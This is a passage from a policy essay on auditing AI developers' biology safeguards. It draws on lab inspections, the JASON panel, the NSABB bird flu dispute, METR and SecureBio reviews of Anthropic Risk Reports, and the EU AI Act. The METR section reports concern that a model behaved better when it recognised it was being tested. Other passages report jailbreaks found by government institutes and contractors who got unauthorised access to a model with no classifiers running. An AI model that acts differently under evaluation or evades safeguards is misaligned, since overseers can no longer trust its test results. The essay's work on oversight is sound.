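New rules in January 2017 required laboratories to validate their methods of killing pathogens. Under a procedure adopted that December, the CDC and APHIS lead inspections of each other's laboratories. An outside review in 2019 made eight more recommendations on independence. By September 2020 the programme was using two scores to decide which laboratories to inspect first, one based on a laboratory's size and pathogens and the other on its past violations. The GAO has closed all 11 of its recommendations as implemented.

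The scores only partly address the criticism. The GAO had asked which laboratory activities were most dangerous, but the scores rank whole laboratories. The second score also depends on the kinds of violation that inspectors already know how to find. The programme has become faster at issuing inspection reports. It issued all of them on time from 2022 to 2024 and 88% on time in 2025, when a government shutdown delayed most of the late ones.

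The Defense Department also made progress on the 35 recommendations from the Army's investigation, although in 2018 the GAO still wanted better management of the department's biosafety programme. In January 2024 the government again proposed to clarify the rules on killing pathogens (Federal Register, 2024). None of these reviews measured whether the changes had reduced accidents, which would be difficult because the programme has no reliable accident count from before 2015.

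### Inspecting a classifier

An inspector could audit an AI developer's biology safeguards much as the programme audits a laboratory, by checking whether the company follows its own confidential rules. This would catch some mistakes. For example, an inspector who compared Meta's old rules with its new guidance could have noticed that the exception covering Öcalan had been lost.

But a classifier constitution contains the developer's confidential decisions about what is dangerous, whereas a laboratory's security plan describes how the laboratory protects a pathogen. The public list specifies which pathogens need protection, and any virologist can read it and argue that the government should remove a virus. An inspector who checked only compliance would leave the developer's decisions unexamined, just as inspectors left Dugway's protocol unexamined.

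An inspector would therefore need the same material for two separate audits.

| Material | Auditing compliance | Auditing the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The full rules and thresholds | Do the training examples cover every rule and exception? | Would independent biologists draw the boundary in the same place? |
| Logs of blocked and allowed requests | Did the classifier decide as the rules require? | Which harmless work do the rules block, and which dangerous work do they allow? |
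| The developer's test sets and results | Did the classifier pass its tests before release? | Do the tests include the most dangerous kinds of request? |
| Power to run new tests | Does the version in use match the documents? | Does the classifier stop requests that the developer did not think of? |

The power to run new tests matters most, because Dugway's records showed batches passing a test that could not reliably detect live spores. A developer's test set can also miss failures. If an inspector submits 300 hazardous requests and the classifier blocks them all, the inspector can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such requests. That conclusion applies only to requests like the 300. If they came from the developer's own collection, the inspector would learn little about a method of attack that the developer's staff had never considered. Outside biologists should therefore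 write some of the tests before they read the rules.

The logs contain private conversations and unpublished research, so inspectors would need confidentiality rules and probably a sample with users' names removed. They would also need legal authority to demand all this material, which AI audit laws are only beginning to provide.

Inspecting a classifier every year or two would be too slow. The select agent programme partly addresses this problem by requiring laboratories to get approval before making certain changes, such as adding a pathogen or a room. It approved 960 such amendments in 2024. Under a similar rule, an inspector could have checked the new classifier constitution in Anthropic's August update before it took effect. However, in 2017 laboratories told the GAO that minor amendments took weeks or months and major ones a year or more, and one laboratory lost a grant while it waited.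 A delay that long would have kept harmless biology questions blocked. An inspector of AI safeguards could avoid some of this harm by letting urgent restrictions take effect immediately and setting a short deadline for reviewing changes that loosen restrictions.

Inspectors' independence would also be a concern, because the government both helped train Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier and tested the company's safeguards. If officials help design a biology classifier, inspectors from another agency should audit it, for the same reason that the CDC and APHIS now inspect each other's laboratories.

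Auditing the criteria also requires a standard to compare them with. The military laboratories wrote four different protocols because there was no scientifically reliable one, and AI developers are in a similar position while the Biosecurity Data Levels lack detailed rules. Until then, an inspector with access to several companies could compare their constitutions and ask each company to justify its differences from the others. Developers cannot make that comparison themselves because they cannot read their rivals' constitutions.

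## What have scientific panels with access to secrets achieved?

An inspector who wants to know whether hazard criteria are scientifically sound needs help from scientists who are allowed to read them. The US government already shows secrets to some outside scientists. JASON, a group of academics with security clearances, has advised it since 1960, mainly on weapons and intelligence. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises it on biological research that someone could misuse. JASON's advice has helped to end at least two weapons programmes. The NSABB's best-known recommendation was to withhold details of two bird flu experiments. It lasted about four months, partly because the government found no way to show the details only to people who needed them.

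### How JASON chooses its members and questions

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, about 20 physicists founded JASON to advise the US government on nuclear matters. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes a group of 30 to 40 scientists, most of them prominent academics and all with top-secret clearances. JASON's own managers invite new members, who can stay as long as they like unless the managers ask them to leave. Members meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California. In 2004 they earned $850 a day, about a tenth of what they could have made as industry consultants.

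Government agencies pay for JASON's studies. An agency brings a question, and JASON works with the agency to make it specific enough to answer with technical arguments. JASON does not advise on policy. In one early study, it examined whether a satellite could detect the heat from a missile launch.

JASON has given up money to keep control of its membership. Around 2001 DARPA, which supplied nearly half of the group's budget, told it to accept three new members. The group refused because the three did not meet its standards, and DARPA ended the relationship. A more senior Pentagon office then gave JASON a new contract.

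JASON has less control over who reads its work. In 2011 between half and three-quarters of its studies were classified. Some agencies ask for an unclassified report from the start, as the National Science Foundation did in 2019 for a study of whether other countries were exploiting open research. Others release a redacted version. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, an online archive, has examples of both. But an agency can also withhold an unclassified report. The Department of Agriculture refused to release a 2016 study of crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019).

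### Programmes that JASON helped to stop

The Army once wanted a rail gun, which fires projectiles with an electric current instead of explosives. JASON found that the gun could outshoot conventional artillery but that nobody could realistically make it small enough for a tank, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme.

JASON has also influenced nuclear policy. In 1995 it concluded that the United States could judge its nuclear weapons reliable without test explosions. According to Finkbeiner, this conclusion allowed President Clinton to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, although the Senate later refused to ratify it. Another JASON study helped defeat the George W. Bush administration's plan for a new warhead. Congress has occasionally blocked further funding for a weapons programme until JASON has reviewed it, so the group can sometimes delay a programme, though it cannot veto one.

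These examples may give too favourable an impression. JASON does not formally track what happens to its advice, and most of its reports go into classified programmes. Officials told Finkbeiner that they ask JASON only when they really want the answer. They gave the hypothetical example of an agency head who already suspects that a technology will not work and wants someone to say so. JASON's record is therefore good evidence that a technical panel can help officials who want its advice, but weaker evidence that it can restrain those who do not.

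### The loss of the Pentagon contract

On 28 March 2019 the Pentagon cancelled its plans for a new contract with MITRE, the non-profit company that administers JASON. Washington Headquarters Services' *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* (2019) said that the Pentagon now needed only one study, so a contract for many made no economic sense. But other agencies had also been ordering studies through the Pentagon's contract. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons, hired JASON directly, but its new contract covered only its own studies, as Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported.

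In December 2019 Congress ordered the Pentagon to keep using JASON. The Pentagon extended the old contract but requested no money for the group for fiscal 2021, so the House of Representatives added $3 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides*. Levinson reports in *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition* that the Pentagon confirmed in late 2020 that it would keep the programme.

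Spending on JASON had averaged $6.6 million a year, a tiny sum for the Pentagon, so cost alone does not explain the decision well. No published evidence shows that officials wanted to punish the group for its findings. Still, when an adviser depends on its clients for money, they can cut its funding without giving a reason that outsiders can test. JASON survived because members of Congress valued it. Other panels have had less protection, and Eos' *Trump Terminates Entire National Science Board* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has eliminated 152 advisory committees at science agencies.

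### The plutonium summary of 2026

JASON was still working for the government in 2025 and 2026. Congress had ordered a study of how plutonium ages in pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. The NNSA is preparing to make at least 80 new pits a year and cites the age of the existing ones as one reason.

In July 2026 the NNSA released a copy of JASON's summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), with every finding blacked out, although the title included the word "Unclassified". It cited a legal exemption that protects internal government advice. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposes the NNSA's plans, protested the redaction in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores*, noting that the government had published JASON's two earlier summaries on the subject. The NNSA released the text on 7 August. JASON had found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly"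 and that the changes did not call the weapons' present performance into question.

The released summary is a good model for a public version. In two pages it gives the main findings and recommendations and leaves out measurements that would help an adversary. The full report is still secret, so readers have to trust JASON's judgement of the evidence, but they can at least compare its conclusions with what officials say about them.

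A short summary can also mislead. In 2006 JASON found that most pits had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. Its two-page assessment in 2019 urged the government to re-establish pit production "as expeditiously as possible". *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (Liang, 2026) says this letter became part of the justification for plans the NNSA had adopted the year before. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) argues that the phrase could also be a rebuke to Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, for neglecting research on ageing. Spaulding works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, so he is not neutral. The 2026 summary is milder, recommending production capacity that "may be needed" for future problems.

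If an outside panel reviewed an AI developer's biology rules, the developer could quote one reassuring phrase in the same way. The panel should therefore write its own public summary and have the right to publish it after giving the developer a short time to point out passages that would help an attacker.

### Two papers on bird flu

The biosecurity board faced a harder question than JASON usually does, because it had to advise on what other scientists could read. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread between people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin submitted his to *Nature*.

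In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the data that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never made such a recommendation before. In 2005 it had supported open publication of research that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus.

The editors agreed to consider leaving out the data, but only if the government created a way for legitimate flu researchers to get them. No such system existed. Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reports that a researcher named Steinbruner and his collaborators had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need one.

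Restricting the papers then created a legal problem, because the fundamental research exclusion from export controls no longer covered the two teams' work once they agreed to limit distribution. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) reports that the foreign experts at the board's next meeting could read the new manuscripts only after the US and Dutch governments had issued export licences. The experts received paper copies and had to return them. An AI developer could face the same obstacle if it showed a foreign virologist unpublished examples that contained controlled technology.

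### The reversal

In February 2012 the teams presented new data at a World Health Organization meeting, and then revised their papers. The board met in closed session on 29 and 30 March to consider the new versions and hear a classified security briefing. The members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

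The members had read the same manuscripts and heard the same briefing, but they disagreed about what Fouchier had made. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority wrote that the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. The minority thought the altered virus did spread through the air and appeared as dangerous as the original strain, which often kills people. The majority also expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous mutations in the wild, but the minority doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of the data.

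The board's options had also changed. Michael Imperiale, a member, told NPR that officials said legal and security obstacles had made selective sharing impossible. The NPR report, which WRVO carried, concluded that this seemed to leave only full publication or none, and called it one big reason for the result. NSABB's later *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) says only that the government had not yet found a system for selective sharing and was still looking. The reversal does not show that the board was wrong in December, because both the evidence and the options had changed, and nobody can tell from the vote which mattered more.

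The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export permit, which he did under protest, and granted it in late April, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Complaints from inside the board

Two weeks after the vote, *Science*'s news service published a leaked letter from Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. He wrote that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which ran the meeting, had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", but that he did not suspect a sinister motive. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises his complaints. It appeared in CIDRAP News, which is published by the research centre that Osterholm directs.

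Osterholm's most serious objection was that the experts who advised the board on how easily an outsider could copy the experiments did the same kind of research as Fouchier and Kawaoka, so a recommendation against publication could have restricted their own work. He also called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. Fouchier had revealed at the meeting that he already had another mutation that was not in the paper, so Osterholm expected the same dispute over the next manuscript.

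Amy Patterson, an NIH official, answered Osterholm point by point. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she said that he had received the draft agenda a week before the meeting and had not commented on it, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. She also said that the board's own members were impartial experts and that Osterholm had confused their narrow task of assessing two papers with the wider policy question.

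Her point about the agenda weakens the charge that NIH arranged the result. But it does not remove the problem of experts with a stake in the outcome, since board members may still rely on a specialist for facts outside their own field. NIH also had a stake, because it had funded the bird flu research. Outsiders cannot settle the argument about the briefing because it is still secret.

### The board's published criteria and its present status

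In November 2012 the board described four attributes of bird flu research that might justify restricting a paper.

- The research produces a strain that spreads more easily, causes worse disease or has a comparable change, with a risk of substantial harm.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Vaccines, drugs or other countermeasures are missing, scarce or unreliable.
- Someone could misuse the work with little further information and with skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

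The board could publish these hazard criteria because they do not tell anyone how to alter a virus. An AI developer could publish rules at this level of detail. But the board's criteria would not have prevented the split over Fouchier's paper, since the members disagreed about whether his virus met the first one. The board also left open whether a study must have all four attributes, and it acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

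The board's status in late 2026 is unclear. Its charter lapses after two years unless the government renews it, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. Its last known meeting was on 21 November 2024, and NIH's *Upcoming Meeting of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* (2024) announced that the board would receive a new assignment there.

The government has moved its main control from publication to funding. A policy of July 2026 bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Borderline projects go to an independent body outside the funding agencies, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised such work, reads the policy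 as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The board had argued in 2012 that officials should deal with dangerous research before anyone has a manuscript to publish.

### The costs of clearing scientists

Requiring a security clearance excludes most foreign scientists. This is a serious loss for a subject such as bird flu, where much of the research and most of the outbreaks are abroad. An AI developer's criteria are usually company secrets rather than classified information, so a confidentiality agreement could be enough. Where the law requires a clearance, panel members who have one could read the rules and ask foreign colleagues general scientific questions, though a careless question might reveal a rule.

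It is also hard to find someone who understands a restricted field and has nothing to lose from the restriction. JASON has partly solved this by using scientists from other fields who learn what they need. When it began to recruit biologists in the 1990s, it also taught some physicists to sequence DNA. But officials complain that JASON's members can be naive, and a physicist may not know which virology methods are routine. A panel on AI biology rules could therefore let working virologists give evidence but leave the vote to a mixed group. The biosecurity board was somewhat mixed in this way. One member, the retired judge Susan Ehrlich, voted with the minority and said that Osterholm's letter made very valid points.

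Whoever chooses the question can keep a panel away from the main problem. NIH asked the board about two manuscripts when Osterholm wanted to discuss future research. JASON members have occasionally started a study themselves. According to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, some of them were alarmed by talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam and wrote a report against the idea in 1967, which stayed secret until 2002. A panel could have a formal right to open an inquiry, much as the EU's scientific panel on AI can alert regulators on its own initiative. It would also need its own budget, because a developer that pays for each study can refuse to fund an unwelcome one. Private reviewers of AI developers have the same problem.

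Neither JASON nor the biosecurity board can make anyone follow its advice. That may be reasonable, since scientists who judge a hazard well have no special authority to decide how much risk society should accept. But a developer could agree not to loosen a rule until a panel has reported, and to publish its reasons if it rejects the panel's advice. Congress has sometimes withheld money in the same way until JASON has reported. The panel would have to work quickly. Anthropic rewrote its biology rules in about six weeks, the length of JASON's summer session. JASON's plutonium study took far longer. Congress ordered it in a spending law for the 2024 fiscal year, and a summary followed in March 2026.

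Publishing a panel's dissent does little harm. The biosecurity board printed the minority's reasons, so readers could see that the dispute was about how dangerous one virus was. A panel on AI could likewise publish its vote and the general subject of a disagreement without quoting the disputed rule.

Fixed terms are a less obvious improvement. They would stop a small group from running a panel indefinitely, but they would also remove experienced members. JASON's members say that learning how the government works takes many years, and its incoming head in 2011 had served for 14 years, less than the median member. Staggered terms of several years would keep some of that experience. The developer should not choose the replacements, because it could then wait for a critic's term to end and appoint someone more agreeable.

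## What can outside reviewers of AI developers see and publish?

Anthropic selects the outside organisations that review its safety reports, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, has to approve the choice. The reviewers can read almost all of a report and publish their disagreements with it. However, a report contains Anthropic's argument about risk and need not include the classifier constitution. Reading the constitution would not have revealed one serious failure either, in which the company's biology classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges.

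### The terms of a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the dangers the company considered, evidence about its models' abilities, its safeguards, and its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the remaining risk.

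Anthropic can redact the public version of a report for legal, commercial, privacy or safety reasons. It must acknowledge each redaction and aims to explain it briefly. An external reviewer gets a much fuller version, from which Anthropic removes only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. It may not keep a passage from the reviewer merely because it is sensitive or might leak. If Anthropic divides a report among several reviewers by expertise, every section must go to at least one of them.

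Anthropic asks the reviewer to publish comments within 30 days of receiving the report. The comments should cover the evidence, the reasoning, any disagreements and ways to reduce the risk further. The reviewer also has to judge the redactions without revealing their contents:

- what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much
- whether its stated reasons are convincing
- whether it balanced its own interests fairly against the public's
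- whether any hidden passage matters to a disagreement between the reviewer and the company.

The last judgement is probably the most useful to the public, because readers can learn from it which conclusions to doubt. A reviewer could write, for example, that the redacted test results weaken Anthropic's conclusion about its classifiers, without describing the results.

A reviewer can also tell which redactions protect the public and which protect the company. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) left out information that could help an attacker, company secrets, and preliminary analyses that might change. Someone who sees only the public version cannot tell which of these a given redaction covers.

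Anthropic's conflict-of-interest rules bar a reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company. Those people also may not have a relative, partner or housemate who works there. Anthropic also says that a reviewer's income and reputation should not depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. The word "entirely" would allow an organisation that gets most of its income from AI developers. The policy does not say who pays for a review.

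### When Anthropic has to ask for one

A review is mandatory only if a Risk Report meets two conditions. First, it must cover a model that has passed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, roughly the point at which AI could replace the company's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Second, its redactions must be so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. Anthropic's officers, its board or the Trust decide whether the redactions are that extensive.

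Neither condition for a mandatory outside review concerns biology. Anthropic has a separate threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but a review would not become mandatory even if a model crossed that threshold and the company redacted the whole biology section.

The Trust can fill this gap, because a policy change in April 2026 allowed it to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the Trust had not requested one for the report Anthropic published on 14 August. A review the Trust requests can also be private, so the public might not learn the findings.

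Anthropic says it wants to make public reviews a regular practice but calls them an experiment, since no organisation has an established procedure for them. That is a fair reason to start cautiously, but a voluntary policy, unlike a compulsory audit, lets the developer change the terms.

Anthropic has already changed its threshold for biology. Until May 2026, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" certain attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic (2026) said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company acknowledged in August that its models might give relevant attackers significant help, but concluded that they had not reached the new threshold. Mowshowitz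 considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about other routes to a weapon.

Anthropic needed only to consult the Trust and get its own board's approval to adopt the new definition, which may well be better. An outside biologist would have been most useful before the change, when someone could still have asked what the old threshold covered that the new one does not.

Outside reviews can also come long after a safeguard changes. The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so it did not have to assess the looser biology classifier that the company announced on 7 August. If the next report takes the full six months and a reviewer then takes 30 days, the public could wait about seven months for an outside opinion on that change.

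### What METR found

METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, has done the most detailed published reviews. It began with a trial in 2025, in which Anthropic gave it all the redacted text of a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) describes the trial as a test of a possible future accountability process.

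In early 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several weak steps in the argument. Its main concern was that the model might have recognised when Anthropic was testing it and behaved better because of that.

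METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such evidence would be less reassuring for biology, because someone could use a model to prepare a weapon in secret for months. A reviewer who examines a model before its release has no record of public use.

METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. In May, METR published its finding that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of its own tests and the lack of any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field.

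The section relied heavily on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "below 50%", so an employee who put the probability at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 0.1%.

Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never answered the question directly. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this mistake. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and wrote a second version of its review to account for the changes.

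METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) also describes the terms of the review, which took 52 days, from 6 March to 27 April, compared with the 30 days in Anthropic's current policy. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review and veto its publication, but it did neither.

The veto was less dangerous because METR could tell the public throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have asked why if nothing had appeared. A reviewer might still soften a criticism to avoid a veto, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic's July policy is closer to what METR wants. It forbids reviewers to disclose confidential information but otherwise lets them publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

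The review also exposed a gap in the duty to judge redactions. Anthropic had not redacted any specific passages for METR to comment on, but the section only summarised the private tests, internal monitoring and survey it relied on. METR did not consider whether Anthropic should have published that material. Similarly, if Anthropic leaves the classifier constitution out of its Risk Reports, the reviewer has no redaction to judge. The duty should therefore extend to any document that the report relies on.

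### Outside reviews of biology

METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons and says it lacks expertise in such subjects. SecureBio, which specialises in biosecurity, is better qualified. It tests models for AI developers and has published a report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model close to the one they will release, and another without its safety training and filters. It chooses its own methods and writes its own public report. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. SecureBio withholds hazardous details itself and says whether the omissions affect its conclusions. It also keeps some test questions entirely private and compares a model's results on them with its results on other questions. A mismatch could mean the other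 questions leaked into the model's training data.

Some for-profit developers pay SecureBio's costs, and in other cases it takes no money. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts funding that depends on the result. Refusing such funding prevents a developer from paying for a particular finding, but the developer could still hire someone else next time. That threat would disappear if every developer paid into a common fund and an independent body used it to pay the reviewers.

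SecureBio's terms do not include a right to read a classifier's rules. Its scientists can use an unrestricted model to find out how much help an attacker would get if the safeguards failed, and the public version to see which hazardous requests get through. A reviewer of a Risk Report can check whether the evidence supports the company's argument. None of this requires access to the rules, so a reviewer could do all of it well and still not know why a question about captopril falls back to a weaker model.

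These reviews also concentrate on dangerous requests that get past the safeguards. Anthropic asks its reviewers to recommend ways to reduce risk but does not specifically ask whether its safeguards block too much harmless research. Reviewers may comment on that, since the Risk Report weighs risks against benefits, but they have more reason to look for dangerous requests that get through, because they would face the same blame as the developer for overlooking one. A second reviewer, perhaps a working virologist, could look specifically for needless blocks.

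OpenAI had SecureBio assess GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, and SecureBio published its own report on GPT-5.5. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk when it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, although it had given outside organisations a nearly finished version to test for other dangers. Anthropic's conclusion about biology depended largely on the judgement of a few experts, which made a second opinion more valuable. An undisclosed review could have taken place, but the public could not benefit from it.

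Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who once oversaw a federal review of biosecurity preparedness, read Anthropic's September report on the five biologists' accounts before publication, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. She said it provided real-world evidence for the fear that people were covertly seeking dangerous help from AI. Monarez gave her opinion publicly and by name, which the experts consulted on the classifier constitution did not do. But reading a company's report on a case is a weaker check than examining the records behind it.

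### Tests by government institutes

Governments have tested Anthropic's classifiers more directly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute both examined several versions before the company released Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that findings from this work helped it strengthen its safeguards. Mowshowitz concludes from the August Risk Report that the British institute finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other methods do.

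The institutes took part early enough to change the classifiers, which a reviewer who receives a finished Risk Report usually cannot do. But they have access because Anthropic agreed to it, and the public knows about their work mainly from Anthropic's description. Like SecureBio, they looked for ways past the safeguards. They found jailbreaks, which is good evidence that outsiders notice faults a company's own staff miss, but it does not show whether the biology boundary is in the right place.

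Giving outsiders access also creates risks. A tester may need a model with some safeguards switched off, and the tester's computers may be less secure than the developer's. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that, after several incidents in outside testing environments, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of precautions. Reading a classifier constitution carries less security risk, because a reviewer can do it in a locked room at the company, on an offline computer, and leave without a copy.

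### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that its blocking classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where it pays people to rate and improve its models' answers. The failure lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced its stricter biology safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people used the platforms, and most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these users, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less skilled attackers that Anthropic worries about.

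A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged conversations, so the classifier's logs would not have revealed the problem. The Next Web does not report who discovered it. An outside tip that April exposed a separate problem: a few contractors had obtained unauthorised access to several models. For about two weeks, they could access one of these models, Mythos Preview, with no blocking by biology classifiers.

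Anthropic then used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed during the eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which people try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public.

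That conclusion depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises hazardous biology. An outside biologist could test this by writing several hundred realistic hazardous conversations, mixing them in with the real ones and counting how many the search finds. This would be a better check than reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges, because misuse would be so rare that a sample could easily miss it. If staff read 10,000 of them and found nothing, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of the exchanges were harmful, but 0.03% of 133 million is still about 40,000.

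The rules in the classifier constitution were never applied to traffic from the feedback platforms, so even excellent rules would have left this gap. An external reviewer who read the February Risk Report would probably have missed it, because Anthropic had not considered that misuse could happen on those platforms. In that report, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low, and in August it revised that rating to low.

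An auditor could have exposed the problem by comparing the number of exchanges on each platform with the number of classifier decisions, because every exchange on a protected model should produce one. The feedback platforms would have had zero decisions. The auditor would need to count exchanges using a system other than the classifier, such as billing or server records, because the same setting had disabled the classifier's own reporting. This check requires no knowledge of biology and reveals no confidential rule.

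Anthropic plans to commission an outside review of its compliance with the policy about once a year. The review will cover the main procedural commitments, such as whether the company published its reports on time, but not the substance of its decisions. Unless the reviewers also count classifier decisions, they could approve the procedures while the safeguards are switched off. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere.

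Anthropic has tried one form of review with much wider access. It let a copy of Mythos 5 search the company's internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the August report misrepresented or omitted anything, or redacted too much. The 24-minute review found one section more reassuring than the full record justified. It also criticized Anthropic for completely redacting an important incident when it could have published a less specific account. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but did not revise the report to address them.

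A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, and its review could have the same blind spots as the company's other work. An outside reviewer with 30 days cannot read all of a large company's records, but could use another developer's model to search them on the company's computers and then check the important findings in person. The reviewer would need permission to search beyond the Risk Report, and Anthropic's policy does not currently give that permission.

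## What can the law make AI developers disclose in confidence?

Anthropic's own policy and contracts determine what its outside reviewers can see. Since 2 August 2026, European Union officials have been able to demand information from AI developers and fine those that refuse. The officials could probably make a developer hand over its classifier constitution, although developers do not have to submit one routinely. But the officials' powers address safeguards that are too weak, and they have no clear way to make a developer stop blocking harmless research.

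### The documents that developers must keep

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. It calls the models behind products such as Claude and ChatGPT general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU amended parts of the Act in July 2026 to make it simpler to apply. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the current text.

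Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. An annex requires the documentation to cover how the developer cleaned and filtered the training data. A developer that removed information about viruses would therefore have to describe its filter to officials, even though users could not tell that anything was missing. Specialised biology models such as Evo 2 may be exempt if they do not count as general-purpose.

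Companies that build products on a model get separate information about its capabilities and limitations, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

The Act places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models because these models could cause large-scale harm, which it calls systemic risk. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

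Article 78 requires officials to keep confidential whatever they obtain under these two articles, including trade secrets. A developer therefore has a weaker excuse for withholding its hazard criteria from officials than from the public.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission can request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, or "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". If this information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and source code, which would let its experts send their own hazardous requests instead of relying on the developer's tests.

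A developer that ignores a request, gives misleading information or refuses access can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

A classifier constitution could count as necessary information, since officials would struggle to judge whether a classifier reduces the risk of a biological attack without knowing what it is supposed to block. A developer might reply that test results are enough. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have decided the question.

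### The Code of Practice

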